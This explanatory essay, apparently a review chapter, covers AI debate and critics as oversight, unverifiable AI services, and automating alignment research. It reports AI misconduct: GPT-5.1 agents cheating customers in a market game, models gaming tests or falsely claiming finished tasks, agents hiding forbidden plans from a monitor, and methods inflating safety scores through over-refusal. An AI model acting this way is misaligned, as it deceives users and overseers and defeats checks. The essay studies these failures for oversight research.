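A developer can ask another AI system to look for errors that people miss. This seems to work fairly well when the critic can compare an answer with its source. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce a specific false claim in such answers and then had AI judges check them. The judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided the false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found a different error in 22. Two others were labeling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a clear false alarm.

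With no false alarms in 25 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 percent. By a similar calculation, the rate of missed errors could be as high as about 10 percent among the passed answers that people reviewed. These figures apply to answers that can be checked against a source. The models that produced the answers had not been trained to satisfy the critic, and such training would reward a model for exploiting whatever the critic overlooks.

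### Debate

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. A judge who couldn't find a flaw unaided may recognize it when the opposing system points it out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the arguments.

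| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people more than a single adviser did. The single adviser is closer to ordinary RLHF, in which a rater sees an answer with nobody arguing against it. But the judges chose between only two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and individuals who had read a debate did only moderately better than that. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

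*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose by 6.9 percent with debate and fell by 1.3 percent with a single adviser. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves.

The benefit of debate seems to depend on what the debaters know. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Debate therefore looks most useful for questions about long documents or specialist subjects, where one side can produce evidence that the other cannot explain away.

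Most of these experiments measured whether debate helps a judge, not the effects of training models to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that used debate for training. In one, debate-trained models gamed their rewards less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In the other, mathematical accuracy rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often, but every method's success rate fell as the stronger system's advantage grew.

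### More time for raters

Giving raters more time should help with questions like those in QuALITY, since the gold labels came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so they could not estimate the effect of extra time. On the QuALITY questions, their evaluators used all three minutes both before and after RLHF. On programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points.

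Time also helps only if raters can see what they need to check. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but they had not seen the full text of the story. Likewise, ten extra minutes would help programmers more if a tool generated difficult test cases for them than if they wrote two or three simple ones themselves, as evaluators in the pilot study did.

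## Buying AI services whose quality the buyer cannot check

Selling access to a model, unlike training it on human approval, involves a buyer and a price, and the seller usually knows more than the buyer. The seller knows which model it runs and how much computing it uses for each request, while the buyer may see only an answer and a bill.

### Choosing from a pool of good and bad systems

For *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues recruited 330 people to make 30 decisions each about skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer on their own or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, but ten new systems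 then appeared, so they could not stay with one that had worked.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. A benchmark group had nine bad systems and one good one. It also saw the quality of the training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. The middle columns of the table follow from the design. The last column shows what people in the first two kinds of group did.

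| Bad systems in ten | Right if choosing blindly | Right if choosing a high score | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Someone who cared only about average earnings would always delegate with three bad systems, never with nine, and with six only if she could see the scores. People adjusted in the right direction but much too little, using AI too seldom when bad systems were rare and too often when they were common. Thirty rounds of feedback hardly corrected their beliefs about how many systems were bad.

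Showing people the scores did not change how often they delegated, but they chose better systems. They got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were bad, while the gain with nine bad systems was not significant. Showing the scores almost entirely offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six, because choosing a high-scoring system when six systems are bad is right 65 percent of the time, nearly as often as choosing blindly when three are bad.

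Even in the benchmark group, people delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions to a system that was right 90 percent of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust as explanations. The group had only 30 members, and the nine bad systems on display may have discouraged them from delegating.

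The researchers fixed the price and the number of bad systems, so the experiment tests how buyers respond to them but cannot show whether bad systems drive good ones out of the market.

### Paying for a treatment you cannot see

The participants at least found out whether each answer was right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer model the harder case of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. Erlei and Meub (2026) use the following numbers for this model in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*.

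A customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. The small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, who gets 1.6 if she doesn't go to the expert.

The expert can cheat by undertreating a big problem, overtreating a small one, or charging for the big treatment after providing the small one. A seller of AI answers could similarly send a hard question to a cheap model, run a long computation for an easy question, or bill for computation it never ran.

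With no rule against cheating, an expert earns the most by giving everyone the small treatment at the big price. Customers expect this, so they value a visit at 5, half the value of a solution. Competition among experts, who set prices in whole numbers, brings the price down to 3. Each customer gains 2 and the expert earns 1 from each visit, so four customers generate a total income of 12.

If customers can verify which treatment they received, the expert must charge the matching price. He will then provide whichever treatment has the higher margin, so customers trust only an expert whose margins are equal, such as one who charges 3 and 7. They pay 5 on average and gain 5, the expert still earns 1, and total income is 24. This assumes that experts are honest when cheating gains them nothing.

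Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may charge what he likes, and customers don't need to see the treatment. He always charges the big price, which competition reduces to 5. His average cost is 4, so customers again gain 5 and he earns 1, for a total of 24.

### GPT-5.1 as expert and customer

Erlei and Meub then had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both roles. In single-round markets with no rule, the experts set prices of about 5 and 8 and planned to cheat everyone, and no customers came. With verifiable treatment, the experts set prices of about 4 and 7, and every customer came. The customers should have stayed away, because the small treatment had the higher margin and was worth only 1 to them on average. When the experts were told to maximize their own income, they set equal margins, and no customers came. The customers seemed to respond to how high the prices were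 rather than to the incentives those prices gave the experts.

Liability brought every customer into the market. The experts charged about 8 whatever the problem, but this only moved money from customers to experts.

Other markets lasted 16 rounds. The table compares GPT-5.1, given no instructions about its goals, to people in an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. "Reputation" means that customers could recognize an expert they had used before.

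| Rule | Predicted income | People: big problems undertreated | People: income | GPT-5.1: big problems undertreated | GPT-5.1: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 73% | 14.3 | 100% | 14.6 |
| Reputation | 12 | 64% | 14.4 | 87% | 20.2 |
| Verifiable treatment | 24 | 53% | 16.6 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Both | 24 | 36% | 18.0 | 99% | 15.2 |

People cheated less than the theory predicts when there was no rule, and more than it predicts when customers could verify the treatment. Their incomes are not directly comparable with GPT-5.1's, because human experts received 1.6 in any round they sat out. Without trade, the human markets would have produced an income of 12.8 and the GPT-5.1 markets 6.4.

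The incomes in the GPT-5.1 columns are also less informative than they look. When treatment was verifiable, nearly all customers took part and nearly all big problems went undertreated, with or without reputation. Income should then average about 12 in both cases, but it was 8.0 in one and 15.2 in the other, probably because about 60 percent of customers had big problems in the first and about 40 percent in the second. Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability often makes AI markets worse, but the undertreatment rates support only the weaker conclusion that verifiability did not make these experts honest.

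Instructions made far more difference. Experts instructed to pursue only fairness between themselves and the customer undertreated fewer than 5 percent of big problems under every rule. In a real market, however, customers can rarely see the instructions given to the seller's AI.

### Is it the model on the label?

Many businesses buy answers through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might replace the model a customer paid for with a smaller model, a compressed version of the same model or a different one. The substitution is undertreatment if the cheaper model fails at the task, and overcharging if it does not.

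In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 services from three popular resellers by comparing the answers with those of known models, and 11 (46 percent) failed. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services, so false alarms cannot explain most of the failures.

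On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Yet the identity test classified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. A buyer can apparently get the right model, or a very similar one, and still get much worse answers.

Results were better on OpenRouter, a platform that directs requests to competing providers and discloses which ones it uses. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". Of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One of the others was probably the right model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved.

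The last service sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Two of three answers identified the model as Gemma, and the number of units of text billed matched Gemma's exactly. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's model, but did not explain the bills. Six days after he reported the service, it was no longer listed.

An AI service's answers can differ from the original model's without any fraud. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave a different spread of answers from the originals. *DiFR* (2025) traced part of the difference at two providers to an older format for the text sent to the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose many such settings, usually without documenting them.

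However, *Token Arena* (2026) reports that compressed versions of one OpenAI model scored 5.5 and 9 points lower on two mathematics tests.

If buyers cannot detect a cheap substitute, an honest provider cannot match its price and may leave the market, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model. These audits found substitution but did not track whether honest providers left.

### Billing for reasoning that buyers cannot read

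Providers usually charge by the token. Many models now write long reasoning before they answer. Buyers pay for this reasoning, but most providers show them only a summary of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. A buyer billed for that many tokens cannot tell whether the model actually wrote them, or whether it needed that many to answer.

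*CoIn* (2025) proposed that an outside auditor check coded records of the hidden text. In tests, this method detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three auditing methods and argued that providers can defeat them because they rely on evidence from the provider. It called for evidence the provider does not control, such as a third party running the request again. These papers show that overcharging would be hard to catch, but they do not show that providers are overcharging.

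### More code than people can review

Firms that use AI to produce their own work also have trouble checking it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can afford to check therefore grows.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes written with AI were about 56 percent larger than others and took 22 percent longer from start to finish. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

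The pattern is weaker in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate for changes made without AI stayed at about 80 percent from 2024 to 2026. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Some firms have dropped human review on principle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the company StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that people must not review code.

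Code that gets less human review may be no worse, since an AI reviewer may catch the same faults. But in *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports Catalini's warning that two AI systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Catalini also worries that AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to check.

A firm may skip checks even when it knows the risk. Suppose a code change earns the firm 100, but one change in twenty has a fault that costs customers 3,000. Having an engineer check for faults and fix them costs 60 per change. An unchecked change costs customers 150 on average, which is more than the firm earns from it. But if customers bear that cost, the firm keeps 100 if it skips the check and only 40 if it pays for one. Using AI to write the code for free doesn't reduce the cost of checking it.

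### Liability, benchmarks and audits

Liability would change the firm's decision, because the firm would then lose an average of 50 on each unchecked change. However, if customers can trace fewer than two in five faults to the firm, skipping the check becomes profitable again. Erlei and Meub's rule worked so well partly because the game made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved, whereas a court requires proof, which the buyer of a credence good often lacks.

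Catalini expects some sellers to accept the risk voluntarily, which he calls "liability as a service". This is a warranty, and it could signal quality as a refrigerator warranty does. It suits errors that are eventually discovered, such as a miscalculated tax bill.

Benchmark scores helped in the experiment with ten systems, but the share of bad systems with high scores was known. If developers learned to do well on the test without improving their systems, more bad systems would earn high scores. With six bad systems, if four earned high scores instead of two, choosing a high-scoring system would be right only 52.5 percent of the time, and people would do better on their own.

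Buyers also have to understand the score. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a reliable provider that is slower and more expensive than its rival. Suppose its reliability is worth 10 to every user and the delay takes away 3. If only a fifth of users understand its certificate, the average benefit users see is 2, which is less than the 3 they lose to the delay, so the better service looks worse. Both providers may then offer low quality, although users would gain from having a reliable one. Better certificates can raise the share of users who understand them, while liability makes providers pay for errors even if no user understands the certificate. Minimum standards rule out the low-quality service, even for users who would be content with it.

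Identity audits, which check which model a provider is running, are currently the most practical of these remedies. Parikh's audit of the OpenRouter services cost $7.20, so a platform could repeat it every week. A dishonest provider could recognize the published questions and send them to the genuine model, but auditors can keep some questions secret. These audits do not check whether the model's answers are right.

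### Where buyers learn from use

The unofficial resellers have little reason to protect their reputations, since individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had already closed.

It should work much better for speed, reliability of service and tasks with a checkable result, such as copying figures from invoices that an accountant later reconciles. These are experience goods, and a business that sends thousands of requests a day learns about them quickly. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the same model's quality differed between providers and changed over time. Its system measured results on live requests and could use them to move work from an expensive provider to a much cheaper one that met the required standard.

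A platform can also learn about providers' quality for buyers who make too few requests to judge it themselves. In the model of *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), a platform observes the quality of each provider's answers and eventually sends nearly all requests to the cheapest provider that is good enough. A provider that lowered its quality too far would lose business even if no customer noticed.

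Both approaches need a trustworthy measure of quality. If the platform relies on an AI judge with a consistent bias, judging more requests will not correct the bias, so *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* recommends adding test questions with known answers. Many services also have qualities that buyers discover late or never. A shop owner who buys an AI-written payment page knows the same day whether it accepts cards, but she may not learn that it leaks card numbers until after a theft, and then only if she traces the theft to the page.

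## Handing AI safety research to AI

AI developers are starting to use AI systems for *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They will use some of that research to help decide whether the next, more capable systems are safe to release. If the research is convincing but wrong, a developer could release a dangerous system and be unable to take it back. By contrast, a shop owner whose AI-written payment page leaks card numbers can at least replace the page after the theft.

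### A cure that a king could not buy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that money cannot buy expertise for someone who cannot recognize it. His example in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by giving them cowpox. The king could have paid the farmer almost any sum, but thousands of healers claimed they could protect people from smallpox, and he could not tell which was right.

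Offering more money can make the problem worse. In Akerlof's market, a higher price brings better cars to market because their owners would otherwise keep them. Pretenders have nothing valuable to hold back, so a higher fee can simply attract more of them. Suppose a fee of 100 attracts one real expert and nine pretenders, and a fee of 1,000 attracts the same expert and 99 pretenders. For a king who picks at random, paying the higher fee cuts the chance of finding the cure from 10 percent to 1 percent.

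### Trials, prizes and easy checks

The king could have judged the healers by their results. Suppose an epidemic infects one unprotected person in five. If 20 people try a worthless remedy, the chance that all of them escape infection is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. About 12 of a thousand worthless remedies would pass this test by luck, and a second round would probably eliminate those.

A prize with an entry fee would keep many pretenders away. Suppose the king charges 100 to enter the trial and pays 5,000 for a remedy that passes. A pretender can expect to win about 58, which is less than the fee, so he stays at home, while the farmer enters. Healers who sincerely believe in a worthless remedy will enter too, but the trial will expose nearly all of them.

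Money could have paid for trials of the remedies, so it is too strong to say that no sum could have saved the king. But he would have had to know to pay for a trial, and how to tell a fair one from a rigged one. That still takes expertise, though this one skill would have let him judge every remedy on offer.

Another reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. A buyer can even check an ability that she lacks. Suppose a woman who cannot tell red from green shows a friend two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. She hides them, secretly flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the friend were only guessing whether she had swapped them, his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

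This works because she knows the right answer each time. The smallpox trial works similarly because everyone can see who fell ill. But checking a claim can be harder than making it. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in one sentence, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Track records, like online sellers' reputations, help only if somebody eventually finds out whether the work was good. Nobody yet has a record of making AI systems safe once they are far more capable than people.

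### How an honest safety assessment could be wrong

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the system, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the research.

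The trouble comes from what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it is hard to write down what makes something a bus, but people do it reliably. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

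Alignment research depends on judgment because researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the behavior they care about.

Scientists in other fields misjudge evidence too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. That mistake did little damage, but alignment researchers may discover theirs when a dangerous system is released.

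### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Human researchers make mistakes too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why mistakes by AI agents would be harder to catch. They start with the effect of training agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They miss 26 mistakes. Suppose that after training, the agent makes 10 obvious mistakes and 40 subtle ones. It makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers with the same catch rates miss 37 of them.

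If training had removed the obvious mistakes without adding subtle ones, reviewers would have missed only 19. The argument is therefore strongest where training creates new errors that people tend to overlook. This happened when models trained on two simple tests wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a name from which the model being tested could infer the test's purpose. Reviewers who are used to human errors may not think to look for this. Once somebody has noticed such a mistake, though, others can check for it, so the greatest danger comes from kinds of error that nobody has seen before.

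The amount of AI research adds to the difficulty, because reviewers under pressure to keep up will check each piece less carefully, and a safety assessment may rest on more papers than anyone can read. Eventually the research may rely on concepts that people cannot follow, and then more time would not help them.

Agents might one day design the measures of safety as well as try to improve results on them. A flaw in a measure would then affect all the later research that used it.

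These are reasons to expect more undetected errors in AI research, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether it contains more of them than human research does. They cite figures from the models' developers showing that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 percent of samples. They acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

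### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new system is dangerous. Ten papers then each report a reassuring result that a safe system would always produce and a dangerous one would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, a dangerous system would produce all ten only once in 1,024 times, and the estimated risk falls to about 0.02 percent.

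Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, and that there is a 10 percent chance that this assumption is false, in which case a dangerous system would pass every test. The 50 percent figure can still be right for each paper alone. But a dangerous system would pass all ten tests about 10 percent of the time, so the risk is about 2.4 percent, a hundred times what the developer believes.

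Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one AI model also share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, so ten papers by ten copies may be worth little more than one. Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such work, and doubt that either is ready. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones, but people cannot confirm this unless they can already judge the new tests. Alternatively, people could break a hard judgment into easier ones, perhaps with help from AI critics or debate. Somebody would still have to combine the answers, and existing methods cannot properly handle correlated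 errors.

### Starting with what experiments can check

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith is more hopeful. He first aims only for AI systems that match the best human researchers, which does not require superintelligence. He argues that if people cannot recognize good research at that level, they could not solve alignment by themselves either.

He sees a weakness in this argument. Researchers judging a colleague's work usually know that the colleague was trying to do it well. They may not know this about an AI system, so they may need to examine its work more closely.

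Carlsmith therefore distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how. People can decide how far to trust an AI system on tasks they cannot check by studying its behavior on tasks they can check and by examining its internal workings. They have to rely more on this evidence about the process when they can learn less from the output.

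Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Ordinary experimental science takes more interpretation, but a wrong interpretation often leads to predictions that later experiments contradict. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and some work on AI risk, people can judge a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging experimental science and a weak record of judging conceptual research.

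He proposes to automate first the alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Developers could then use a great deal of that research to find the most effective ways to supervise AI, and apply them to conceptual alignment research. He adds that companies have a commercial reason to solve similar evaluation problems, because they want to automate biology and other sciences. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in those fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment research.

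Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build the first trustworthy AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues point out, however, that even routine experiments involve judgment. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith's order of work seems sensible either way, but it postpones less of the problem if such choices strongly affect the final risk estimate.

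### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested the kind of research that is easiest to check. Working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, they chose ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

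For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. It could see the other agents' methods and scores but not the benchmark questions.

The score measured how much a method closed the gap to a perfect result. A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a single benchmark without improvement reduced the overall score to zero.

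On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then had another AI system try to provoke bad behavior from the models in conversation, and rated the worst of it from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, and the retrained model was still often deceptive.

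The improvements also came with a decline in the ability to follow precise instructions, which fell in all ten cases and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check was too weak to catch this decline because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

For a human comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

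Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors of the same typical size, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The comparison does show that agents can try far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers.

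The study also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On a second benchmark the method closed 2 percent of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 12 percent. In a similar test with requests for harmful information, some methods earned high scores by making the model refuse harmless requests too. People had to foresee this and add a rule against it.

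A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the monitor may have missed other cases.

In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the early Opus model's safety score reached 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet was working to improve the score on the same kind of audit used to evaluate the result.

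### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from research papers that were not yet public. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second asked for a way to detect when a model that analyzes tables of data is given unexpected data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as if for a leading conference.

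They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other failed to find a detector and concluded that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

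Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, although each had more than half of its $3,000 left. Here AI systems seem to have been better at finding flaws than at avoiding them in their own research. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

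Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but their evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

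The two studies fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI research will advance fastest where results are easy to check, but they are not a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to assess their own progress. The standards also differed, since no conference reviewers judged the retraining methods.

Neither study tests the case that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which research convinces experts but is wrong. The reviewers had spent months working on the same questions and could see the flaws in the rejected papers. The agents were also fairly honest about their results. They dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or misrepresented data in the final papers.

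Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would come closer. Non-experts could judge work with AI help on subjects where experts already know the answer, or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. These tests would show which review methods catch the most errors. But the team hiding errors can only ask for ones it has thought of, so a good result would be weaker evidence that a method catches unfamiliar errors.
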